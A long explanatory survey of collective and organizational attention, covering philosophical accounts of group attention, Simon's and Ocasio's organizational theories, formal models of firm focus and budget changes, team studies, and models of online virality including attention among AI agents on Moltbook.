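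The hiring committee's agenda was a strong habit in this sense, because it kept five people from discussing a subject they were all thinking about. It selected research at the expense of teaching, it shaped the decision, and the committee could have amended it. Joint commitment gives the same result, but procedures better explain how the pattern can last, since the next committee might use the same agenda simply because it was in the folder.

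That possibility is a problem for Kaeslin's suggestion that a group's inclinations are, in some sense, always in line with its initial commitments, because the group creates its procedures afterwards to serve them. Groups often inherit procedures or copy them from elsewhere. If this committee had sincerely wanted a good teacher but used an old agenda designed for research posts, it would have been much like the person who wants to eat healthily but reaches for the sweets.

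Kaeslin also distinguishes focused attention from what she calls open-minded attention, in which someone deliberately suspends her usual way of bringing things to the foreground. A gardener who always looks at the berries might stop herself and notice the leaves. The committee could have built this into its procedures by adding a final agenda item for anything in the file that the other items had left out. It would probably have taken five minutes, since everybody already had the information.

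Kaeslin considers whether strong motivation could replace procedures, using the example of a group of friends who have cleaned their neighbourhood's streets every week for twenty years. She says that if the members change and some are no longer friends, the group will need policies to keep going. If it admits only friends, or expects newcomers to become friends, then friendship is how it has institutionalized its commitment. This reply comes close to making her claim true by definition, because almost anything that kept a group steady could then count as an institution.

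*Collective Attention Beyond Institutions*, a 2026 preprint, challenges accounts of this kind with evidence from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. It treats attention as an effort to control how people take in information, so that they can draw conclusions and act under uncertainty. The preprint distinguishes "organic" from "mechanistic" attention. In organic attention, people adjust their efforts to how uncertain a question really is, so they keep working on the difficult parts. In mechanistic attention, a platform designed to maximize engagement redirects those efforts, so people stay active but their attention is scattered.

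The preprint measures how much of the work of resolving uncertainty remains undone and how far participants persist with it in a coherent way. On the talk pages, the remaining work stayed within bounds and participants' efforts were aligned. The preprint concludes that institutions make collective attention more stable but aren't necessary for it.

This doesn't refute Kaeslin, who says that institutions are necessary for virtuous attention, not for all attention. Wikipedia is also a doubtful example of a group without institutions, because it has written policies on sources and neutrality, guidelines for talk pages, and administrators who can block disruptive editors. The discussions do seem to pass the effect test, since they lead to changes in articles. But a measure of how well people's efforts line up can't by itself show that the editors as a group have any control over where those efforts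 go. A better test would compare groups with different amounts of formal structure that work on similar questions.

### Letting shared interests decide

A proposal by Jennings might cover groups with no agenda and few rules. It extends her account of attention in one person, which *The death and rebirth of attention* (2024) describes in terms of conflicting interests. She uses "interest" for something that pulls a person one way or another, not only for what would make the person's life go better.

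Suppose someone is having dinner with a friend when her phone buzzes. She is curious about the message but also wants to hear the end of her friend's story, and if these were her only interests, she would turn to the message. Evolution and upbringing supply many such pulls. But Jennings holds that a person can, with effort, "press the scales" in favour of one of them. The person's many other interests, such as being a good friend and not letting her phone run her life, together settle which of the two gets priority, rather than a separate inner self. In this sense the whole person controls a part of herself. Jennings thinks this is a real power that neurons and genes don't fully determine, and that it is the basis of free will.

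A sceptic might answer that only the person's competing motives are at work here. If the wish to be a good friend and the irritation with the phone together outweigh curiosity, that looks like some parts of the person prevailing over another. Jennings thinks that what matters is how the parts are related, and says that evidence from neuroscience points to an emergent subject that directs attention, meaning one that arises from the parts without being reducible to them. The disagreement is about whether such a subject does anything that its parts, in those relations, don't already do.

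In the abstract of a March 2026 talk for the University of Coimbra, Jennings argues that the account scales up easily to groups. The interests that a group of people share would jointly determine which of two competing group interests "finds expression". This depends only on relations between the parts, so the group doesn't need to have experiences. It also doesn't need collective intentionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) defines as the power of minds to be jointly directed at objects, facts, goals or values. This is an advantage over Browne's approach, because millions of strangers can share interests without agreeing to anything.

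In the hiring case, the competing interests are strong research and competent teaching. The members may also share an interest in the department's reputation, in a quick decision and in staying on good terms with one another. If these shared interests together explain why research prevailed, then on Jennings's account the committee attended to research, regardless of the members' private worries.

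But suppose the dean's office had imposed the agenda. We can find out what controlled the discussion by asking what would have happened if the members' shared interests had been different. If student numbers had collapsed and all five had cared most about teaching, a committee that set its own agenda would probably have changed it. With an imposed agenda, the members would have gone on discussing research. Their shared interests would not have determined what they discussed, so the committee would fail the control test.

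The account may attribute attention to groups that are too loose to have it. Buyers' interests jointly determine, through the price of steel, how much goes into cars and how much into bridges. Some uses are selected over others, and this affects what people build, but hardly anyone would say that the steel market was paying attention to cars. Jennings could reply that rival buyers don't share the relevant interests. She would then need to explain how many members must share an interest, and how strongly, before it belongs to the group.

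Jennings presents truly collective attention as a possibility she has begun to explore, and the signs she mentions are weak. One is that online activity makes people more polarized although they don't see themselves as polarized, which she says is what one would expect if the group were responsible. However, people misjudge themselves for many reasons, and someone whose views shift along with their friends' may not notice the change. Another possible sign is the online backlash known as cancelling, since punishment is important in holding groups together. But thousands of people individually getting angry at the same post would produce much the same backlash.

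She is more interested in cases where a group has conflicting interests and the network of relationships among its members best predicts what it will do. Her example is a Spanish party that opposed Catalan independence but supported pardons for Catalan separatists. Such cases would be stronger evidence, especially if people with the same interests resolved a conflict differently when they were connected differently. That would show that the structure of relationships affects what a group does, though a sceptic could still deny that the group was directing anything.

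Jennings has also applied these ideas to AI. According to its abstract on the philosophy website PhilPeople, a paper she co-wrote argues that AI systems lack the self-determining attention that agency requires. It proposes that we should instead understand these systems as collective agents.

### Whether the members control it

Lars Moen, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, accepts that a group's attention can differ from its members' attention. In a talk called "The Attention of Corporate Agents", he argues that individuals nevertheless control what the group focuses on, so the group doesn't control its own attention. If he is right, no group passes the control test. He concludes that individuals, not the group, are responsible for what the group does.

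The talk parallels Moen's published work on group beliefs. In *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2023), Moen replies to philosophers who argue that a group can act on attitudes that few or none of its members hold, and so must bear responsibility itself. He points out that members behave strategically, as in the tenure vote. In an earlier paper, he argues that this behavior may leave a group with false beliefs, and that treating the group as an agent then won't help explain or predict what it does.

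Agendas allow this at least as much as votes do. Two members who badly wanted the candidate might have proposed the research-only agenda because they had seen her teaching record. The committee's attention would then have differed from that of all its members, as in the original case, but two people would have arranged it, and the dean would have good reason to blame them.

The best reply is that a group can control its attention through what its members do, just as a person controls hers through what goes on in her brain. In the original case, nobody was scheming. No single member could have changed the agenda, and each thought the others were content with it. The five could have changed it together by proposing an amendment and voting on it, which is how a committee redirects its attention. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, adds a practical reason to hold some organized groups responsible.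 Individuals may each bear too little responsibility to account for a harm they caused together, so blaming only individuals would leave a gap. A critic might ask whether the group could have done otherwise, since people often assume that responsibility requires free will. *Do group agents have free will?* (2023) notes that few philosophers have discussed group free will in any depth. But in at least an ordinary sense, the committee could have put teaching on its agenda.

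The comparison with a brain is limited because committee members, unlike neurons, have plans of their own. A chair who alone decides what the committee discusses can steer it for her own purposes, and Moen's description fits that committee well. It fits less well when any member can add an item that the others have to consider. So groups seem to differ in how much control they have over their attention, and looking at who can change the agenda is a way to find out how much. Moen's argument is a good reason to check this before blaming a group, but it doesn't show that every group would fail the check.

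### Whose goals the idea serves

In a talk called "(What) Do We Want Collective Attention To Be?", the philosopher Eve Kitsik, who is editing the *Synthese* collection with Browne and Watzl, asks whether it is useful to think as if groups had attention of their own. She sees some benefits. A group has limited time, space and money, and has to decide which information to make easy to find. Thinking in terms of collective attention encourages people to ask whether the group is using these resources in a way that serves its goals.

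But Kitsik warns that people who think this way tend to adopt the group's point of view and put its goals ahead of individuals' wishes. They may override a person's wishes about how others attend to her. Suppose the university discovers that it underpaid a lecturer for years because she is a woman. Having everyone discuss her case might help the university reform, and a dean who thought only about what the university ought to attend to could make it the centre of a campaign. But the lecturer might prefer to get her back pay quietly and have her colleagues talk about her research.

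One can answer that none of these accounts of collective attention implies that a group's goals matter more than anyone's wishes. They describe what a group attends to and leave open what it should attend to. List and Pettit, for example, treat some groups as agents but don't think that groups matter morally in themselves. The university could also manage its attention for people's sake by making it a rule to ask them before it publicizes what happened to them.

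The idea can serve individuals too. If the lecturer had complained for years and every administrator had read her letters, sympathized and passed them on, her grievance would be that the university hadn't paid attention to her, even though each administrator had. Kitsik's warning still has some force, because it concerns how people tend to think, not what the idea logically implies. A university's managers usually decide what it attends to, and they may find it easier to see what the university needs than what the lecturer wants.

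## How organizations direct their limited attention

A payroll clerk might be the first person at the university to notice the lecturer's low pay. While correcting an unrelated mistake, he sees that she earns 4,000 pounds a year less than a man who started the same job in the same month. The university can't fix this until the news reaches a committee that can change salaries, and the news could get lost at six or more points along the way.

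The clerk might never notice the difference, because his job doesn't require him to compare salaries. He might notice it but take it for a quirk of one person's contract. He might report it to a head of department who has no say over pay and assumes somebody else is dealing with it. The personnel director might leave it off the pay committee's agenda, or put it last at a meeting that runs out of time. The committee might discuss it and postpone a decision, because it has a procedure for regrading jobs but none for back pay. Or the committee might vote to pay her, and the instruction might sit unread in someone's inbox.

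If an issue had an 80% chance of getting past each of these six points, only about 26% of issues would get past all of them, even if nobody decided to ignore one. But a committee doesn't have time to consider everything that every clerk finds odd, so an organization has to drop most of what its members notice. Much of the research on organizational attention is about how organizations select the rest.

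### Dividing the work of noticing

Herbert Simon put limited attention at the centre of the study of organizations in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). People making a decision can think of only some of their options and foresee only some of the consequences. Simon thought that organizations make up for this by giving each member only a small part of the problem to attend to.

*Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) describes how an organization shapes its members' decisions by dividing the work among them, setting standard practices, passing decisions down through a chain of authority, providing channels for information, and training them to decide in line with its goals. Employees can then attend to many different things at once, and most can do their jobs without thinking about what the others are watching.

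The drawback is that people may see every problem in terms of their own part of the organization. In 1958, Simon and DeWitt Dearborn asked 23 executives from one company to read a description of a steel firm and name its most important problem. Five of the six sales executives named sales, but only five of the other 17 did. The sample was small, and a larger study of managers by James Walsh in 1988 found little sign of the effect.

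Simon (1971), in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, argued that a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention", because information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. He concluded that a new department or computer saves the rest of an organization attention only if it takes in more information than it sends out. A personnel office that turns 300 letters from staff into one page saves the pay committee a lot of reading. An office that emails everybody a weekly page of charts probably gives them more to read. But the one-page summary could omit the lecturer's letter, much as the orchestrator's report omitted the security hole.

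### Situations, channels and rules

The management scholar William Ocasio developed Simon's idea into the attention-based view of the firm. In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997), he argues that what decision-makers do depends on which issues and answers they focus on, and that what they focus on depends on the situation they are in. He also argues that the firm's rules, resources and relationships determine who ends up in which situation, and which issues and answers they encounter there.

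Ocasio supports the second claim with field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and others. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and less still when there was exactly one piece of litter on the ground. They also littered less after watching someone else drop litter in a clean place. If they had simply been copying one another, seeing someone litter should have made them litter more. Ocasio argues that a single violation draws attention to the rule against littering. That seems right, though how people behave in a car park may be weak evidence of how executives behave in a boardroom.

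In a firm, the situations that shape attention are mostly what Ocasio calls channels, such as meetings, reports and budget requests. Details of these channels, such as time and place, affect what people attend to. A committee that meets in a factory is more likely to think about production problems than one that meets at headquarters. If the pay committee meets in June and the budget closes in May, the committee will see back pay as a matter for next year.

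What Ocasio calls attention structures include the firm's informal rules about how to get ahead, its influential people, their positions and its resources. These structures make some issues seem more important than others, direct decisions to particular channels, and give people reasons to care about particular things. If the committee's chair earns a bonus for staying within budget, he may see the lecturer's claim as a cost overrun.

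Ocasio defines organizational attention as the socially structured pattern of attention among a firm's decision-makers. He holds that only individuals attend and denies that this pattern belongs to a collective mind, though some philosophers think a group can have attention of its own. The pattern depends on who hears about what, and when, so it is more than the total of individuals' attention.

Ocasio's framework is a good checklist for finding where an organization lost track of an issue. It is less useful for predicting which issues will be missed, because it names so many influences that almost any outcome would fit. Ocasio himself says that his model is not a full theory of how firms behave.

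The framework also covers how those in charge distribute attention more fully than how a clerk gets any. *Triadic Attentional Processing and Buildup of Joint Attentional Engagement*, a 2026 article, tries to fill this gap by arguing that initiatives from below gain support when people act as brokers and persuade others to attend to the same thing together. On this account, the clerk might do best to find someone who knows a member of the pay committee.

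According to Ocasio's more recent theory, in *Attentional Control* (2025), organizations direct attention from the top down through institutions, organizational structures and processes, managers, and algorithms. In the lecturer's case, a law might require the university to publish its pay gap, the pay committee's terms of reference might cover back pay, or the personnel director might raise the matter herself. Software could sort the personnel office's mail and determine which letters a person reads first.

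Such software can drop an issue before anyone has seen it, and it can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases. It could also do better than the clerk, since a program that compared every pair of salaries would find gaps nobody had thought to look for. It is less clear that algorithms belong on the list as a separate source of control. If the personnel director chose the sorting rule and understands what it does, she is controlling attention through the software, but if nobody can explain why it puts some letters first, it makes more sense to count the program separately.

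*Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl, 2024) offers some evidence that software can steer a group. The researchers gave 20 teams of three or four people a hard puzzle and an AI assistant that could only speak, and randomly varied whether its information was helpful or misleading. The assistant's remarks changed what the teams discussed and how they discussed it. But these teams could hear the assistant and argue with it, which people can't do with a filter they don't know about.

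### Why it can pay to listen to only a few people

In *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus*, Dessein, Galeotti and Santos (2016) use a mathematical model to work out how a firm should divide its attention. The firm has n tasks, such as engineering, purchasing and marketing, with one person in charge of each. Each person learns something about her own task that nobody else can see, which economists call a local shock. For example, the head of marketing might learn that customers now want smaller machines. She decides how much to change her plans in response, and the people in charge of the other tasks then try to adjust to her changes.

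Things can go wrong in two ways. She may adapt too little to what she has learned, or the others may fail to match what she does. The loss from her task is

M × (her action − her shock)² + C × (the sum of (each colleague's matching action − her action)²),

where M is the cost of adapting badly and C is the cost of coordinating badly.

The firm can avoid bad coordination by having everyone stick to a plan, but then nobody makes use of what she has learned. Or people can adapt and tell one another about it in meetings, which take time. If a task gets t hours of meeting time, the chance that the others find out what its head has done is

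r = 1 − e^(−λt),

where λ measures how well people communicate. Each extra minute on a task therefore helps less than the one before. If the others don't find out, their best guess is that she followed the plan.

Let α be the share of her shock to which she responds, so that 0 means following the plan and 1 means adapting fully. The best choice is

α = M / (M + C(n − 1)(1 − r)).

She should therefore adapt more when her colleagues are more likely to hear about it. With this choice, the expected loss from her task is M(1 − α) times the shock's variance, which measures how unpredictable the shock is.

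In a simple example with five identical tasks, M, C and the variance all equal 1, and an hour of meetings on one task gives the people on the other tasks a 90% chance of learning about its shock. Without meetings, each person responds to a fifth of her shock and the total loss is 4.00. The table shows the loss when the meeting time is divided equally among some of the tasks and the rest get none.

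| Tasks sharing the time | 1 hour in total | 2 hours in total | 5 hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.49 | 3.24 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 2.97 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.99 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 3.57 | 3.03 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 3.58 | 3.07 | 1.43 |

If the firm has only one hour of attention, it does best to spend it all on one task, even though the five tasks are identical. The head of that task then responds to 71% of her shock, and the other heads still respond to 20% of theirs. If all five shared the hour, each would respond to 28%. With two hours, the firm should focus on two tasks. With five hours, it has enough attention that it should give every task an equal share.

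Attention and initiative reinforce each other. Someone whose colleagues listen to her can safely respond to what she learns, and the more she responds, the more they need to listen. Someone whom nobody listens to has to stay close to the plan, so listening to her would be a waste of time. Diminishing returns favor spreading attention more evenly, and this effect outweighs the first once the firm has enough time to listen to everyone.

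If some tasks matter more than others, the most important ones get the attention. Dessein and colleagues point out that a task that becomes slightly less important can then lose all of its attention, and the person in charge of it can lose all of her influence over the others. The model also implies that larger firms should focus on fewer tasks and that firms with better communication should spread their attention more widely. Dessein and colleagues cite evidence that the top executive teams of Fortune 500 firms have almost doubled in size in recent decades, mainly because more managers of particular functions joined them. This fits the model, but firms may have had other reasons to add executives.

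The advantage of focusing can be small. In the one-hour column, the best and worst choices differ by less than 3%. The model also assumes that everyone wants what is best for the firm, so nobody exaggerates her shock to get more meeting time. The firm divides up its meeting time before anyone knows how large the shocks are, whereas a real firm would change its agenda in an emergency such as a warehouse fire. The model therefore explains a firm's standing priorities better than its response to emergencies.

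An organization can ignore some of its members without anybody making a mistake. A university might be right to run its payroll by fixed rules and save its meetings for other things, even if a lecturer with a pay problem is ignored as a result.

### Why budgets mostly creep and sometimes jump

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner have applied Simon's ideas to governments, notably in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). Hundreds of agencies and subcommittees can work on different subjects at the same time, but major changes usually need the president or the whole of Congress, who can take up only a few subjects at once. The remaining subjects stay with the agencies and subcommittees, which mostly carry on as before.

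Jones and Baumgartner built a database that sorts congressional hearings, laws and spending since the 1940s by subject. Hearings on a subject were sometimes rare for years and then multiplied. For example, a small circle of officials and companies who favoured nuclear power controlled policy on it for a long time, but lost that control once critics had won the attention of other committees and agencies.

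Their best-known evidence comes from year-to-year changes in about 60 categories of American federal spending, adjusted for inflation. Compared with a bell curve, far more of these changes are close to zero, fewer are moderate, and far more are huge. The changes would roughly follow a bell curve if the government weighed many separate pieces of news each year and responded to each in proportion. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a change more than 40 points from the average would occur about once every 260 years across 60 categories. The American budget has had many changes of that size since the Second World War. Jones and a large group of colleagues found a similar pattern in other democracies in 2009.

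Jones and Baumgartner explain the pattern by limited attention. A problem grows while the government is attending to other issues, so the government has to make large changes once it turns to the problem. In the 1960s, for instance, crime rose for several years before it became a leading national issue, and federal spending on law enforcement then grew very quickly.

Vetoes could also explain this pattern. A system with many of them would change little for years and then a lot at once, even if everyone had been watching the problem all along. Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen (2003) found that changes were more extreme in American institutions where it was harder to act, which suggests that such obstacles matter too. A mixture of stable and volatile programmes could also produce the excess of tiny and huge changes. The distribution of budget changes is therefore weak evidence about attention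 on its own. Records of hearings are better evidence because they show what Congress spent its time on.

### Measuring attention in teams

Some researchers have tried to measure collective attention in much smaller groups. *Collective Attention and Collective Intelligence* (Woolley, Chow and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the quality and coordination of members' focus. The researchers studied 146 teams of four, which included anywhere from zero to four women. They randomly assigned each team to elect a leader for the whole session, elect one knowing that they could vote again later, or have no leader. Each team then spent 23 minutes on a test of collective intelligence, a set of varied tasks that measures how well a team works together.

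Every member wore a microphone, and a computer recorded who was speaking in each tenth of a second. The researchers measured how much members' speech clustered in the same periods, a pattern they call synchrony. They also counted competitive interruptions, in which one person starts talking over another, who then gives way.

Teams with a secure leader were more synchronized than teams that could replace their leader (by 0.44 standard deviations) and teams with no leader (by 0.51). They also had fewer competitive interruptions than either, by about half a standard deviation, or roughly four per session.

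Neither synchrony in speech nor interruptions were related to collective intelligence across all the teams. Synchrony was associated with higher scores only in teams with a majority of women. For each standard deviation increase in synchrony, scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher in teams with three women and 0.32 higher in teams with four. Interruptions were associated with higher scores only in all-male teams (0.28 standard deviations per standard deviation). The evidence that these relationships depended on gender was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048 for synchrony and 0.035 for interruptions), so the findings need replication. The evidence that leadership affects how people talk is stronger, at least for strangers in a two-hour session.

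*The Attention-Directing Ability of Teams*, published in July 2026, covers a less artificial setting, using records from an open project in which 2,233 volunteers worked on responses to Covid-19 through the messaging service Slack. The project's 79 teams could apply for small grants in five rounds, which gave 240 usable observations, each of one team in one round. Reviewers scored proposals in only 44 of these.

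The study distinguishes 18 kinds of action, such as mentioning a colleague, replying or sharing a link. For each ordered pair, it estimates how well the amount of one action in a given hour predicts the amount of the other in the next. Teams whose signals tend to precede more activity get a higher score for attention-directing ability, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the whole community, mentions of a particular person drew more response than announcements to everyone. The clerk would therefore probably do better to write to the personnel director by name than to post in a general channel.

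Teams with more of this ability were more likely to apply for a grant. After a correction for which teams chose to apply, they also got better reviews, scoring about 0.23 points higher on the reviewers' five-point scale for each standard deviation of ability.

However, attention-directing ability was closely correlated with the number of messages a team sent (r = 0.76), and the number of messages predicted reviewers' scores better than the ability did (r = 0.53 compared with 0.38). The study estimates that 77% of the ability's effect on applying, and 89% of its effect on scores, came through the number of messages. It concludes that the ability works by getting people to put in more effort. But keen teams may write more, and so also reply more. The data can't rule this out because teams weren't randomly assigned their level of ability.

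The result also depends on how the researchers built the measure. Their main version averages only cases in which a signal precedes more activity. When they also counted cases in which a signal preceded less activity, the ability no longer predicted either outcome. They argue that the concept is meant to capture successful attempts to get a response. That is reasonable, but the finding is less secure because it holds only when the other cases are left out.

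Both studies measure coordination among members more directly than they measure a group's attention. Woolley and colleagues recorded when people spoke, and the Slack study counted actions of various kinds. Neither measure depends on what the team attended to or neglected, so a team that spent the whole session talking about football could do well on both. The Woolley study also treats synchrony and interruptions as two forms of collective attention, but teams with more of one tended to have much less of the other (r = −0.56), so the two can't simply be added together to measure how attentive a team is.

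Coordination of this kind may still help a group attend to something, since the clerk's discovery will have no effect if nobody answers him. A 1985 experiment comes closer to measuring whether it does. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, the groups usually picked the best candidate. When the researchers divided the best candidate's good points among the members, so that each knew only some of them, the groups usually picked someone else. Together, the members knew enough to choose correctly, but much of what only one of them knew never affected the decision.

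## How attention rises and falls in large populations

If the university never answers the underpaid lecturer, she might post her story on a social platform, where no committee can put it on an agenda. A ranking program determines how many strangers see it, and each of them chooses whether to read it and pass it on. By the next morning, she may have anywhere from eleven readers to two million.

Researchers who study such cases mostly use "collective attention" to mean the total attention of a population's members, not the attention of the group itself.

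### What the totals count

In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019), Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues counted Twitter hashtags (labels that users attach to posts on a topic), Reddit comments, Google searches, cinema tickets, phrases in books, citations of physics papers and visits to Wikipedia pages. They assumed that a topic gets a small share of the available attention each time somebody discusses it or looks it up.

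Each of these counts leaves something out. A two-second page view counts as much as a twenty-minute one. A thousand comments could come from a thousand people or from 50 who wrote 20 each. The number of shares omits everyone who read a post without sharing it.

That last omission can be misleading. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, built an imitation social platform and gave British and American participants two minutes to scroll through 100 or 120 political posts, half from the left and half from the right. The site showed only the start of each post, so people had to click "Read more" to see the rest. For each standard deviation further right a participant was, the odds of opening a right-wing post rather than a left-wing one rose by only about 8%, while the odds of liking or sharing one nearly doubled. Someone who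 saw only the likes would think that participants mostly read posts from their own side. Clicks are an imperfect measure too, since people can read a headline without opening the post.

### Growing popularity and fading novelty

An early and influential model comes from Digg, a news site whose users submitted stories and voted for the ones they liked. Stories that quickly got enough votes moved to the front page. Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, tracked 1,110 of these stories minute by minute and described their growth with the equation

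Nₜ = (1 + rₜXₜ) × Nₜ₋₁.

Here Nₜ is the number of votes at time t. Xₜ is a random positive number that represents how fast the story would spread if it stayed fresh. The novelty factor rₜ starts at 1 and falls towards zero. More votes bring more readers, who add more votes, but the percentage growth tends to shrink as the novelty fades.

In the made-up example below, a story starts with 100 votes, X is normally 0.5, and novelty halves every hour.

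| Hour | r | Ordinary story | Story with a lucky first hour (X = 0.8) | Story that never gets old (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 150 | 180 | 150 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 188 | 225 | 225 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 211 | 253 | 338 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 224 | 269 | 506 |

Luck matters most at the beginning. If the same good luck had come in the fourth hour instead of the first, the story would have had 232 votes at the end of the fourth hour, not 269.

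Because luck multiplies in this way, the model predicts very unequal vote totals, and Digg's were unequal. The curve that Wu and Huberman fitted to nearly 30,000 front-page stories from 2006 implies that a typical story ended with about 700 votes, while roughly one in 40 got more than 2,600. Novelty faded so fast that half of a story's expected growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, came in its first 69 minutes on the front page.

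rₜ probably measures more than novelty. New stories pushed old ones off the front page, usually after one to two hours, so a story lost its prominent position at about the same time as its freshness. Wu and Huberman mention both causes but combine them in a single factor. Digg could have tested how much of the decline came from fading novelty by keeping some randomly chosen old stories at the top of the page. Platforms also favour new material on purpose. According to *On Online Attention Dynamics* (2022), YouTube's developers listed freshness as one of three major needs of its recommendation system.

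### How a few items come to dominate

Lilian Weng and her colleagues showed that a few items can become hugely popular even if none is better than the rest. *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention*, a summary from their research centre, CNetS at Indiana University, attributes this to competition for people's limited attention combined with the structure of the social network.

In *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (2013), Gleeson, Ward and colleagues simplified the model enough to solve it mathematically. Each user has a screen that holds one item. At each step, a randomly chosen user either posts something new or reposts what is on their screen, and the post replaces what is on their followers' screens.

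Suppose everyone has ten followers and follows ten people. When a user reposts a joke, it appears on ten more screens. But on each of those screens, a post from any of the ten people its owner follows may replace the joke. Once every screen is full and new items are rare, the joke gains screens on average about as fast as it loses them. Chance then leads most items to disappear soon after they start and a few to spread very widely.

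The model implies that items with at least 10,000 posts are about a tenth as common as items with at least 100. In older models, where an item attracts people in proportion to its total popularity so far, the ratio is at most a hundredth. Gleeson and colleagues report that data on Twitter links, YouTube views and Facebook apps are typically closer to a tenth.

The result doesn't depend on celebrities, since it holds when everyone has the same number of followers. It requires both limited attention and a network along which items can spread. The model doesn't show that quality is irrelevant on real platforms, but if the lecturer's post gets eleven readers, that is weak evidence that people don't care about unequal pay.

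### Whether topics are passing faster

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues studied the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter in each hour from 2013 to 2016. In 2013, 25,031 different hashtags reached the top 50 and stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours each. In 2016, 36,703 did, for an average of 11.9 hours. Peak use stayed about the same, but hashtags rose and fell more steeply. Popular films, phrases in books, Google searches and Reddit discussions showed similar changes over different periods. Wikipedia visits and scientific citations showed no clear trend.

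They explain the change with a model in which people imitate one another, get bored with a topic as they consume more of it, and turn to competing topics. For a topic with no competitors, the peak height is

K × p / 2c,

where p is the rate at which people produce material on the topic, c is the rate at which they consume it, and K is a constant. If both rates double, the peak stays the same, but the topic rises and falls in half the time. The weekly number of tweets with top-50 hashtags did roughly double, from two million in late 2013 to four million at the end of 2016.

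When Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues fitted the full model to one year's data, they could reproduce the other years by changing only this shared rate. But a good fit doesn't rule out other causes, such as changes in how Twitter chose what to show people. The speed-up was also weaker among less popular hashtags. *Competition Dynamics in the Meme Ecosystem (2021)* supports the general explanation, since it found that memes had shorter lives as people created more of them.

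In a statement published by the Bernstein Network, a German neuroscience organization, the researchers said that their data support only a claim about the collective attention span, though newspapers often take such findings to mean that people can't concentrate any more. Suppose a million people each spend ten minutes on a story. If the story reaches them gradually over two days, it gets attention for two days, but if it reaches them all within an hour, the attention ends in little more than an hour, even though each person spent the same ten minutes on it.

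### Influencers, campaigners and ranking programs

Some social media users have far more influence than others over what people notice. Smith, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent structures of attention on social media are driven by amplification*, studied two "attention brokers" on Twitter (now X). One was Jorts the Cat, a comic account with about 200,000 followers that supports trade unions. The other was the novelist J.K. Rowling, who has 14 million followers and often retweets campaigners on one side of the dispute over transgender rights.

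A post may already be going viral when a broker retweets it, so a rise in the poster's followers is weak evidence that the retweet caused it. The researchers therefore compared how quickly the broker's followers and other users started following the retweeted account in the two weeks before and after each retweet. For example, if the daily rate rises by ten per million among the broker's followers and by three per million among other users, the researchers attribute the difference of seven per million to the broker.

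In *Analyzing Online Structures of Attention*, Smith (2025) found that two brokers' followers became significantly more likely to follow an account on the day the broker retweeted it. The effect was not clearly significant on later days, but it may still have a lasting effect because people rarely undo a follow. Earlier research cited in the paper found that under 3% of follows disappeared over four months. The study covers only these two brokers, which the researchers picked because they were known for this behaviour, and people may not read what the accounts they follow post.

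Campaigners without a famous ally have to amplify one another. *Say their names* examined attention on Twitter to Black victims of police violence. After a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, attention to many earlier victims revived. The names that stayed visible longest and ranked highest were also those that users retweeted most. Most victims never received measurable attention. The researchers think that attention and amplification are each hard to get without the other, and the lecturer would face the same difficulty.

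Ranking programs can break or reinforce this circle. Barrie and colleagues point out that platforms increasingly show people posts from accounts they don't follow, chosen using signals such as likes and watch time. The lecturer could therefore reach strangers without a broker. But if people like their own side's posts and open posts from both sides, a feed based on likes will probably become more one-sided than a feed based on what people open.

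### Attentional domination

In a talk called "Attentional Domination", Watzl argues that influence of this kind can amount to power over people. In his sense, one person or group dominates the attention of others when it can impose its will on what they attend to, for instance by controlling what they see and hear. He thinks everyone is vulnerable to this, because nobody can do anything useful with their attention without relying on outside influences. He compares such control to control over a city's transport system. Whoever runs a feed affects what people attend to, much as whoever runs the trains affects where they travel.

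One objection is that controlling what people see isn't the same as controlling what they attend to. Smith and colleagues stress that brokers expose their followers to new accounts rather than persuading them to follow those accounts, and most followers ignore any particular account that a broker retweets. Watzl can answer that a railway company has power over its passengers because they can choose only among the stops it serves. This answer is convincing when a platform hides a post altogether, but less so for Jorts the Cat, whose followers can easily unfollow the account.

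Domination also requires someone who has a will to impose. A company whose ranking program maximizes the time people spend on its site may not care whether they look at posts about unequal pay or about cats. But it could start to care and change the program without asking anyone, and Watzl's definition covers having that power, even if the company doesn't use it. His charge seems fair where one company selects what most people see and its users have no say in the selection and no good alternative.

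### Attention among AI agents

Moltbook, a site that opened in January 2026, works like Reddit except that its members are AI agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed the site's first eight months, when about 185,000 active agents wrote over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

| | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in a post's comments, relative to those it already has | falls roughly in proportion to 1/age | falls roughly in proportion to 1/age (Twitter) |
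| Exponent for comments per post (higher means fewer giant discussions) | 2.2 | 1.7 to 1.9 (Reddit) |
| Upvotes when a discussion is ten times as large | about 6 times as many | about 10 times as many (Reddit) |

The first row concerns the same quantity as rₜXₜ in Wu and Huberman's equation. On Moltbook, as on Twitter, most posts fade within hours and a few last for days. The clearest difference is that upvotes on Moltbook grow more slowly than discussion does. De Marzo and colleagues tested several explanations for this, including downvotes and the author's standing, but none accounted for it.

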